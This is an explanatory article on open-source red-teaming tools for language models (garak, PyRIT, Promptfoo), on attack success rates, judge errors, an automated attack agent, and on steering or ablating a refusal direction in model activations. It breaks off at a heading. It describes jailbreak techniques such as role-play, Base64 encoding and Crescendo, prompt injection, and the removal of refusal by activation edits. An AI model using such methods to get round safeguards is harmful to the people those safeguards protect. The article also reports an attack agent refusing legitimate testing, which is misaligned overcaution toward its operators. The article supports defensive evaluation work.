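# Open-source red-teaming tools for language models, and what tests inside the model show

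## Where a language model can be tested: text, tokens, embeddings and activations

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Computer security teams have long worked this way. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tester usually tries to make the model produce output that its developer trained it to withhold, or act against the wishes of the person using it. Much of the software for this work is open source, so anyone can download, read and alter it.

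Some tools send text to the model and score its reply. Others load the model on the tester's own computer and change the numbers inside it while it runs. Both kinds usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack produced output that a judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model) counted as harmful. A 90% success rate looks the same in a table whether the attack used only text or changed the model's internal state, but the second kind of attack requires access to the model's files.

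### One sentence, from text to reply

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive teaching tool, traces the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers" through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model small enough to run in a web browser. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. This text becomes four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". A token is often a whole word with the space in front of it, and sometimes a fragment of a word.

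Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, and that number identifies one row of a table that the model learned in training. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. The model adds a second vector for the token's position to preserve word order. The rest of the computation uses the four resulting vectors, one per token, instead of the text.

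These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the query of "powers" with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the vector for "powers". The model masks later tokens, so information only moves forwards. The second part is a small network that processes each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

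The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), the two open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have 24 and 36 layers. A four-token sentence produces 96 activation vectors in the smaller, 24-layer model, counting one vector per token per layer. A tester with the right access can read or overwrite any of them.

At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's vector into a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

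$p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88 at $T = 0.5$, 0.73 at $T = 1$ and 0.62 at $T = 2$. The software draws one token at random from the distribution, often after discarding unlikely candidates, appends it to the input and runs the whole computation again. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker, which completes the reply. Because the draw is random, a model may refuse a request in one run and comply with the same words in the next, so a test result means little without the sampling settings and the number of attempts.

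### Inputs that no keyboard can produce

Every typed text gives a token sequence, and every token sequence gives a sequence of embeddings. The reverse fails at both steps.

A language model can process some token sequences that its tokenizer never produces from text. *What Language is This?* (2026) uses the example of "hello", which a vocabulary might allow as "he" + "llo" or as "hell" + "o". An ordinary tokenizer picks one split, so typing the word never produces the other. There are also single tokens that no text produces. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look for them by turning a token into text, tokenizing that text again and checking whether the same token comes back. When it doesn't, the usual cause is a configuration error or a conflict between tokens from training and manually added ones.

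One such check can settle the matter for every possible text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) gives the reason for tokenizers that build tokens by merging neighbouring pieces: the merges are local, so a token that does not emerge from its own spelling cannot emerge from a longer text either. (Some tokenizers, Llama 3's among them, also look up whole pieces of text directly and skip the merging, and a few of their tokens are reachable only by that shortcut.)

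A finished product can further limit which token sequences a user can produce by typing. Chat models rely on special control tokens, for instance to mark the start of an input, and Land and Bartolo point out that a product that cleans its input can stop users from entering them. So if a red-teaming tool searches over token sequences and finds one that works, it must still convert the sequence to text and tokenize it again before anyone can claim that a user could have sent it.

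Moving from tokens to embeddings expands the set of possible inputs much more than moving from text to tokens does. There are already too many token sequences to try them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such strings. They are still separate points, while embeddings lie in a continuous space that includes the points in between. A toy vocabulary of three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, is enough to show this.

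| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.92 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.67 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.81 |

Someone who types can only place A, B or C in a given position, but someone who has the weights can bypass the embedding table and feed in (0.7, 0.6), perhaps after an optimisation procedure has adjusted the vector step by step until the model gave the reply the tester wanted. No token has that embedding. The nearest is B, at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.67, which is far in a vocabulary whose closest tokens lie 1 apart. Rounding the vector to B gives the model a different input and may well change the reply. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between discrete attacks, which manipulate tokens, and embedding-space attacks, which manipulate the vectors directly and need access to the model itself.

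Activations give a tester more freedom than embeddings. A tester who can overwrite the vectors at, say, layer 10 can install any state that some embedding would have led to, and other states as well. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) conclude that almost surely (with probability one) no prompt produces the states that researchers create by adding a vector to the activations, a method called steering. Prompts reach only a countable set of points in activation space. The distance between a steered state and the state from any given prompt is a smooth (technically, real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.

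Mishra and colleagues also tried it on three small open-weight models of roughly half a billion to a billion parameters, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. An algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from ordinary activations failed on the steered ones at the first token. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, as in the toy table, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

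The theorem concerns only exact equality of internal states and leaves open how close a prompt might come to an exact match. It does not cover quantized models, whose numbers are rounded to save memory, although one experiment with such a model agreed with it. It also does not concern the model's replies. Mishra and colleagues note that a typed prompt may still get the same harmful answer through different internal states.

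### Who can reach which level

The tests someone can run on a model depend on their access to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the tester designs inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights, the activations, the ability to retrain the model, and the gradients (numbers that show how a small change anywhere would alter the output). Grey-box access is anything in between. In practice, most testers have one of three kinds of access.

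| Position | What they can put in | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a product | Text and whatever files the product accepts | The reply | Their own input |
| API customer, whose software calls a model on the provider's servers | Text, usually including a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words) | The reply, sometimes token probabilities, and the logs of their own application | Their own prompts, data, filters and tools |
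| Holder of the weights | Any text, token sequence or embedding | Every activation and gradient | Activations and weights |

The middle row is not sharply separated from the others. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API, so customers can change weights they never see. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which an outside auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

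The term "grey-box" also varies in meaning. For Casper and colleagues, grey-box access means a limited view into the model, such as its embeddings or sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for people who investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong, uses the term for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model. Such a company has the system prompts, document store, server logs and record of tool calls, but not the weights or training data. If a test report describes access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell which kind the testers had.

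Testers with more access to a model can run more kinds of attack. According to Casper and colleagues, a tester who can only query the model can run test sets and manual attacks, but gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and attacks on the latent space (the model's embeddings and activations) require at least de facto white-box access. Che and colleagues add that testers can't try every input, so the worst behaviour they find this way is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

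*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Those results apply only to the inputs the auditor tried and the system as it was that day. They still provide much more information about a product than white-box results do, because the product's behavior also depends on everything around the model.

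### The model and the product around it

A deployed system consists of the model, its system prompt, the filters on input and output, the tools it can call, the data it can look up, and the rules on who may use it. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, it called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the models into many different systems. It warned that some developers would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its own products, and that once the weights were released it could not revoke access or add mitigations against a determined attacker. According to its help page for the open-weight models, OpenAI also does not receive the data that people send to copies on their own infrastructure unless they choose to share it.

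Testing the bare model can make a product seem more or less safe than it is. In a library's enquiry assistant, for example, the model might write something harmful that an output filter then blocks, so the model would fail a test that the product passes. Or the model might refuse every harmful request in a test set, but use the product's email access to send messages on a stranger's instructions. A black-box tester would notice the second failure but could not trace the first to the model because, as Casper and colleagues observe, black-box access does not allow anyone to study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

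The two failures in the library correspond to two attacks that people often confuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, and the target is the model's training. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is usually the victim. The hidden instructions need not ask for anything a model would refuse. Recommending one brand over another in a summary, or forwarding a message, is an ordinary task, but it becomes an attack when the request comes from someone who has no right to direct the model.

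Prompt injection is possible because the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved page all end up in one token sequence and pass through the same layers. Developers mark who is speaking, and the gpt-oss chat format, for example, encodes a hierarchy of roles. But those marks are tokens too, and the model only learns to follow them in training, since the architecture doesn't enforce them.

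Researchers do not always follow these definitions. Schwinn and colleagues, for instance, use "prompt injection" for earlier work in which the attacker appends an optimised string to a harmful request, which is a jailbreak by the definitions here. When comparing studies, it is safer to check who supplied the malicious text than to rely on the term in the title.

### Notebooks and toolkits

Much of the work on activations is shared as notebooks, which are documents that combine explanatory text, runnable code and the code's results, including charts. A reader can run a notebook from the top and change a line to see what happens. This suits work inside the model, where the researcher loads an open-weight model, picks a layer, looks at the vectors, adjusts something and looks again. The code is often short, and its core is commonly a hook, a small function that is attached to a layer and reads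 or overwrites the activations as they pass through.

A notebook is convenient, but it typically records one experiment on one model, with the choices that happened to work written into the code. The results it shows may come from an earlier run or from running the cells in a different order. A later version of a library can also break the notebook, and there may be no one committed to fixing it.

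A maintained toolkit is a software package with a common interface, documentation and people who look after it. In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe one that can change activations, an open-source library from IBM. They built it partly because researchers tend to give each steering method its own conventions, which makes the methods hard to compare directly. The library sorts interventions by whether they act on the prompt, the weights, the activations or the way the software picks output tokens. Changes to the activations last only while the model runs, unlike changes to the weights, which stay until someone reverses them. Every method uses the same pipeline, so a user can run several on one task, vary their strength and score them with the same metrics.

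Notebooks and toolkits overlap, since Miehling and colleagues ship their own worked examples as notebooks. Other people can use a notebook to repeat the original demonstration, and a toolkit to apply the same method to another model, or another method to the same model, without rewriting the experiment.

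## garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo: testing through the text interface

The most widely used red-teaming toolkits work only through text, so a tester can use them on a commercial model behind an API as well as on a downloaded one. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four of these tools and finds the same basic design in all four. An attacker component supplies prompts, the target model answers, and an evaluator (the judge) decides whether the attack worked.

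The attack prompts can come from a stored list or from a language model that writes new ones during the test. garak mostly uses stored prompts and simple rules that look for certain words in the reply, while PyRIT mostly uses language models both to write the attacks and to judge the replies. This difference affects what each tool finds and how reliable its scores are.

### How a garak scan works

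garak is a free command-line program that NVIDIA maintains. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. The project's own description, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, likens it to nmap and Metasploit, two standard programs for finding weaknesses in computer networks.

The user first names a target, and garak loads the matching generator, the code that passes prompts to the target and collects the replies. The name "generator" refers to the target, which generates text; the code itself doesn't write the attacks. Some generators run a downloaded model on the user's machine, others call a provider such as OpenAI or Amazon, and one connects to any web address that returns plain text or JSON, a common data format. With this last generator, the user can test a whole product, including its filters.

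garak then runs its probes. A probe is a set of prompts, or a procedure for producing them, that targets one weakness. Some probes use role-play to get around the model's training, and others hide an instruction in an encoding such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. There are also probes that check whether the model recites its training data, or whether it writes code that depends on software packages that don't exist. (An attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name.) In one probe a small attacker model, built on GPT-2, reacts to what the target replies, but NVIDIA still calls that one a prototype.

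garak sends each prompt several times, ten by default. It passes the replies to detectors, each of which looks for a particular failure, and every probe comes with a list of the detectors that suit it. An evaluator then adds up the results. garak writes a report with an entry for every attempt, and a separate hit log of the attempts that succeeded, so a tester can go back and read the actual replies. NVIDIA gives "840/840" as an example of a result. It means that the target produced 840 replies and all 840 seemed acceptable. At ten replies per prompt, that is 84 different prompts.

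A good score doesn't always mean that a model is safe. In NVIDIA's results for the encoding probes, ChatGPT did much worse than text-babbage-001, an older and smaller OpenAI model that followed hidden instructions in only two of the encodings, probably because it couldn't decode the others. Bad scores can mislead too. garak includes a dummy target, for use in development, that always returns an empty reply. The dummy fails some probes, such as those that present a contentious claim the model should refute. An empty reply contains no refutation, so the detector counts a failure even though the reply is harmless.

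### How PyRIT builds a conversation

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which has used it in more than 100 operations. It is a library, so the user writes a short program that assembles an attack from parts. A target is anything that can receive a prompt. A converter changes the prompt before it reaches the target, for instance by translating or encoding it. A scorer assesses the reply. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists converters for text, audio, images, video and files. It also lists scorers that use a language model, a commercial content filter or the user's own rules.

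Suppose a tester wants to know whether a library's enquiry assistant will reveal what another member has borrowed. She gives PyRIT that goal, sets the assistant as the target, and adds two more language models, one to attack and one to judge. The attacker model writes an opening message, perhaps a harmless question about how loans work, and a converter translates it into Welsh. The assistant replies, and the judge model checks whether the reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker model uses the conversation so far to write the next message. The loop stops when the judge reports success or the conversation reaches a limit.

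The judge therefore decides both whether the attack succeeded and whether the conversation should continue, as Brokman and colleagues point out. If it wrongly reports a success, the attack ends and the false success goes into the results. If it misses a real success, the attacker model continues the conversation even though the attack has already worked.

Several published attack strategies fit this loop. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, which exploits a model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has the attacker model write several variants of a prompt, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest.

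A PyRIT score can be a yes or no, a rank from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who wants a success rate from the last two has to choose a threshold, and a lower threshold gives a higher rate.

PyRIT's users can rewrite the instructions of both the attacker model and the judge. Brokman and colleagues recommend PyRIT for red teams that design their own tests and are willing to work on those instructions, and garak for groups that need a broad, ready-made set of tests for many different uses. A garak scan is easier to repeat because its stored prompts stay the same, whereas an attacker model may write a different conversation every time. But developers can train a model to refuse the prompts on a public list, and the model may then pass the scan and still fail on reworded versions of those prompts.

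### Promptfoo and tests for one application

Promptfoo is for developers testing an application they are building. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, the developer writes a structured text file that describes the tests and specifies the model or application to call. Plugins generate the adversarial prompts, Promptfoo sends them, and an automated grader marks the replies. Since the test is in a file, the developer can store it with the application's code and rerun it after every change.

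An application needs its own tests because what counts as a failure often depends on its purpose. A library's application, for example, shouldn't reveal another member's loans or cancel a fine without authority, but a general list of harmful requests won't cover either failure. To generate such tests, a tool needs a description of what the application is for and what it must not do.

Brokman and colleagues describe how this works in Giskard, another open-source tool, using an assistant for organising workshops as their example. The user first describes the assistant in ordinary language. In most cases Giskard also has a list of requirements that the assistant's replies should meet, either ready-made or written by a language model for the attack in question. Another language model uses the description and the requirements to write prompts that might make the assistant break them. The judge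 then checks the replies against the same requirements. The user has little to do, but a badly chosen requirement will distort both the prompts and the judge's results.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, a platform for running AI "coworkers" in businesses, once the deal was complete. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still under an open-source licence, with a free edition for up to 10,000 probes a month. All three main text-based tools therefore belong to companies that also sell AI models or products. Anyone can still read the code and check what a test does, but a buyer who wants an independent assessment should know who maintains the tool.

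The licences and release dates below come from the same index, which took them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. PyRIT's release number is an exception because the index lists version 1.1.0, from 4 September, while Microsoft's page in the Python package directory lists files for 1.2.1.

| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | Access needed | Object tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | API, web endpoint or local model | A model, or a product behind a web endpoint |
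| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 | API or custom endpoint | A model or application, often over several turns |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | API or the application's endpoint | One application, retested after each change |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.6 of its agents package (25 October 2026) | Replies, plus a description of the application | One application |
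| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.9 (12 November 2025) | Replies, through a Python program | Models and agents |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) | API or local model | Models and agents, in evaluations of many kinds |

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo can all run without the model's weights, but they differ in how much of a product they can reach. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application as well as the model alone, and whether it can plant instructions in the documents, web pages and tools that an agent reads. A tool that only sends chat messages can find jailbreaks but will miss most prompt injection.

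### What an attack success rate counts

All these tools can produce an attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ test requests and $k$ attempts at each, it is

$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le k} J(x_i, y_{ij})$

where $y_{ij}$ is the reply to attempt $j$ at request $x_i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts the reply as harmful and 0 if not. The maximum means that a request counts as a success if at least one of its $k$ attempts worked.

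The number of attempts counted can greatly change the success rate. Suppose garak's 84 prompts get ten replies each, and every prompt works exactly once. Then 84 of the 840 replies are harmful, a rate of 10% per reply. If each prompt counts as one test request, the same replies also correctly give an $\text{ASR}_{10}$ of 100%, because every prompt worked within ten attempts.

A measured success rate of zero is also uncertain. If a tester makes 60 independent attempts, each with a true chance of success $p$, the probability that all 60 fail is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 0.05 when $p$ is about 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 60 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts with no successes.

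This limit only applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. A tester can't learn from 60 refusals of plain English requests how the model would respond to requests in Base64. The attempts also have to be independent, and repeats of the same prompt may not be. If the 60 attempts were six prompts repeated ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The sample is then only six prompts, and up to about 39% of prompts of that kind could still work.

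Small chances add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. But attempts may not be independent. An average of 1% could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the others never do, in which case an attacker who repeats one of the other 99 will never succeed. An attacker who revises the message after each refusal, like the attacker model in PyRIT, may also do better than one who repeats the same message.

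### How judges go wrong

The formula does not account for errors by $J$. Brokman and colleagues read examples of these errors and found that simple rules and language models tend to fail in different ways.

Rules misclassify responses because they don't account for context. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the model had used it when it said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak detector looked for the name of a role-play character followed by a colon. The model took on the role but left out the colon, so the detector did not count the attack as a success.

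Language models used as judges can follow context and still misapply their instructions. In a PyRIT test, the target refused and then gave the harmful information in the same reply. The judge detected the harmful information but counted the attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal. Giskard produced the opposite error. A model had generated a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems, although the assistant's description ruled out any such feature. When the assistant properly refused to help with hacking, the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way to report problems.

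To measure how often this happens, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (a Meta tool that concentrates on insecure and malicious code) against four models, using about 5,000 prompts in total. They labelled more than a thousand of the replies by hand and compared these with the tools' labels. All four tools made substantial errors. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. For one group of garak prompts, meant to draw out biased or abusive text, the tool reported a 23% success rate on the model Command-R, with an even larger margin of error of 26.4%.

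The jailbreak results from the same study also differ widely between tools. The percentages below are rounded and come from each tool's own judge.

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

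The attack success rate for GPT-4o is 55% in one row and 8% in another. The order of the models also differs between tools. Command-R is the easiest to break in the garak and Giskard results, but nearly as resistant as Llama 3 in the PyRIT results. The tools use different prompts and different judges, so we can't tell from the table how much of the disagreement comes from each. Either way, success rates from different tools are not comparable.

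Brokman and colleagues conclude that the language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable than the other tools' judges. They may well be right, but some of the error margins behind this ranking are suspiciously small. One of PyRIT's is 0.01%, and about a thousand labelled replies, spread over dozens of combinations of tool, attack and model, are far too few to measure an error rate that low. The finding that every tool's judge makes errors looks better supported than the ranking.

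The percentages are out of date, because the study used garak 0.9 and an early development version of PyRIT, and both tools have gone through many releases since. But the problem remains, and in 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues listed the accuracy of automated scorers among the limitations of their own system. They noted that these scorers can overestimate severity, or count a reply as a full jailbreak when it only partly complied and added safety warnings.

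Judge errors matter most when harmful replies are rare. If $a$ is the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$r = s a + f (1 - a)$

With $s$ = 80% and $f$ = 10%, a model that produces harmful output 10% of the time has a reported rate of 17%, and more than half of the reported successes are false. If a developer cuts the true rate tenfold, to 1%, the reported rate falls by only a little more than a third, to 10.7%.

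A tester who has labelled a sample of replies by hand can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for the true rate, $a = (r - f)/(s - f)$. In the first case this gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which matches the true rate. The accuracy of the correction depends on the labelled sample, and an estimate for one kind of attack may not hold for another. Brokman and colleagues want regulators to require a minimum accuracy from each tool's judge for each class of weakness. A tool whose judge falls below that minimum would not count as able to detect the class, even if it has prompts for it.

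### An agent that assembles the attacks

PyRIT and garak users still have to choose the attacks, configure them and interpret the output. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent to do most of this work. The user types a goal in ordinary language. The agent picks an attack strategy, adds transforms (Dreadnode's equivalent of converters) and scorers, writes a Python program that combines them, then runs the program and reports the results. It can choose from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. The underlying library is open source, but the agent also needs access to Dreadnode's platform.

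They tried the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 goals covering harmful and biased content. Its three strategies were Crescendo, TAP and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), which refines prompts in a graph rather than a tree as TAP does. The agent combined these strategies with four transforms (two kinds of role-play framing, translation and Base64) or used them without a transform. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, without anyone writing code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

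That number is hard to reconcile with the outcomes that Dheekonda and colleagues list for the same attacks.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

Full and partial successes together come to 421 of the 674 attacks, or 62.5%. The 85% seems to come from the platform's 573 findings, since 573 is 85% of 674. Of these findings, 421 had medium severity or higher, which is exactly the number of full and partial successes. The other 152 had low severity, with scores from 0.3 up to 0.5. The matching totals suggest that these 152 were attacks that ended in a refusal. If so, setting the threshold low enough to include them raises the success rate from 62.5% to 85%.

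The rates for the individual strategies are 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP, which cannot average to 85% under any weighting. They may instead be the share of goals that each strategy achieved at least once. The agent also ran fewer than the 1,020 attacks needed to cover every combination of goal, strategy and transform, so the strategies may not have been tried on the same tasks.

The 85% success rate is per attack, and an attack took 11 or 12 trials on average, so it isn't the chance that a single harmful message gets through. The trials weren't independent, because each strategy builds on earlier replies, but if they had been, a chance of about 15% per trial would have been enough to reach 85% per attack. Repeated trials also make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it would produce at least one false success in about 20% of attacks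 with 11 independent trials.

One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged them. A separate judge might have caught errors that the two roles share. Dheekonda, who also helped create PyRIT, explains the choice of model in an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Models with strong safety training often decline to write attacks on sensitive subjects. The orchestrating agent also sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. The safety training of an agent's models therefore affects which tests it will run, and the subjects it avoids may be the most dangerous.

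The 573 findings range in seriousness from ransomware and instructions for self-harm to a job advertisement for a software engineer written in gendered language, which received the maximum score of 1.0. The platform grades the advertisement as high rather than critical, but it counts the same as the ransomware in a success rate. Operators can reclassify findings after reviewing them, and the platform then recalculates the totals. Help Net Security warns that teams will need people to decide which findings are real risks and which are artefacts of the scorer, and that teams can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security.

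The result also covers a narrow range of models and attacks. Llama 4 Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, and Help Net Security notes that an 85% result on such a model is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The test used three of more than 45 strategies and four of more than 450 transforms. Dheekonda and colleagues write that a full assessment would take days, which they still consider a large improvement over weeks of manual work.

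They didn't compare the agent with human experts, so their estimate of the time saved rests on their own experience of how long such work takes. They cite an earlier study, with some of the same authors, of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. In that study, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. That supports automation in general, although the people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the agent at long-range reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack.

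## Notebooks that steer activations, and the refusal direction

Tools such as garak and PyRIT look for a prompt that makes a model misbehave. In the summer of 2023 Nina Panickssery, then on a training programme for alignment researchers, tried to get the same result by changing a model's activations while it answered plain questions. She used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and shared the notebook so that others could rerun the experiment.

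### Subtracting refusal from Llama 2

Panickssery needed a set of questions, each answered once with a refusal and once with compliance. She wrote a few examples by hand and generated the rest with two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-4. Both models produced even answers that a chatbot is supposed to withhold, though she had to reword some requests. A script then turned each question into multiple choice, with the refusal and the compliant answer as options A and B.

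This method later became known as contrastive activation addition (CAA). *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The model reads a question followed by one of the two letters, and the researcher records the activation at that letter. She does the same with the other letter and subtracts one activation from the other. The two texts differ only in the letter, so most of what they share cancels out. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all the questions.

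Before steering, Panickssery plotted the model's activations on refusing and complying texts at each layer. The two groups began to form separate clusters around layer 10 of 32. In similar data on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the clusters appeared around layer 14, so she thought refusal might be a simpler or shallower concept. She also compared the vector with the activations at each token of ordinary replies. Activations on phrases like "I cannot provide instructions" pointed the same way as the vector, and those on phrases like "examples of" pointed the opposite way, so the vector tracked something like refusal.

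She then subtracted the vector at different layers and strengths while the model answered questions that it usually declined. The effect was most noticeable at layers 10 to 20, but many of the replies were barely coherent. The model said that it wanted to take over the world, with an "ahoy" in the middle of its answer. When asked about a political party, it claimed to have many opinions and kept repeating that it was just an AI. At some layers it listed stereotypes about women, which it normally refused to do, but the list included being a successful and confident businesswoman.

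The model's answer about taking over the world is poor evidence of hidden ambitions. Under the same intervention, the model also said that it loved cereal and ate it every morning with a spoon and a bowl. The most likely explanation is that the vector suppressed the model's habit of declining personal questions, and that the model then made up an answer to whatever it was asked.

Panickssery hypothesised that if a behaviour is easy to trigger inside a model, some prompt can probably trigger it easily too. If so, a tester could skip the search for prompts. A model that stayed well behaved under small internal changes would also offer a stronger guarantee than one that had only passed a list of test prompts. More speculatively, she suggested that the method might reveal hidden goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

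One reader of her post objected that an attacker can't add a vector without access to the activations, so nobody could jailbreak GPT-4 this way through OpenAI's interface. A developer can still use steering as a test. Another reader asked how much adversarial prompting a vector of a given strength corresponds to, and how much safer to consider a model that withstands it. The experiment didn't include a way to convert vector strength into an amount of prompting, so it's unclear how much stronger the "stronger guarantee" is.

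A third reader asked why one would prefer steering to adversarial training, which might produce internal states closer to those that occur in real use. Panickssery replied that steering was not necessarily better, but that it might need less computing power and a less exact description of the target behaviour, and could help explain the mechanism. She was much less certain that it would uncover a wider range of behaviours. Researchers have since tested her hypothesis by running internal attacks and prompt attacks on the same models.

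### Adding, subtracting and ablating

Later work mostly computes the vector from whole requests instead of multiple-choice answers. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and takes the difference of means:

$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is $r$ = (2, 0), so the refusal direction in this example runs along the first axis.

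A researcher can use this vector in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of it to an activation $x$, and a negative multiple subtracts it:

$x' = x + \alpha r$

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the vector scaled to length 1, here (1, 0), the formula is

$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$

The table applies both operations to an activation from a harmful request, (2.5, 0.7), and to one from a harmless request, (1.2, 0.9).

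| Operation | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.9) |
| Add the vector ($\alpha$ = 1) | (4.5, 0.7) | (3.2, 0.9) |
| Subtract it ($\alpha$ = −1) | (0.5, 0.7) | (−0.8, 0.9) |
| Subtract it twice ($\alpha$ = −2) | (−1.5, 0.7) | (−2.8, 0.9) |
| Ablate the direction | (0, 0.7) | (0, 0.9) |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the refusal direction it contained. At normal strength, the harmful request ends up near the harmless ones, but at double strength it ends up at −1.5, far from both averages. Later layers then receive values that rarely or never occurred in training, which may be why strong steering so often produces garbled text.

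Ablation has no strength setting. It always sets the first number to 0, so later layers can't use that number to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But the harmless average was 1, so an ablated harmful request still differs from a typical harmless request that hasn't been ablated.

### One direction in thirteen models

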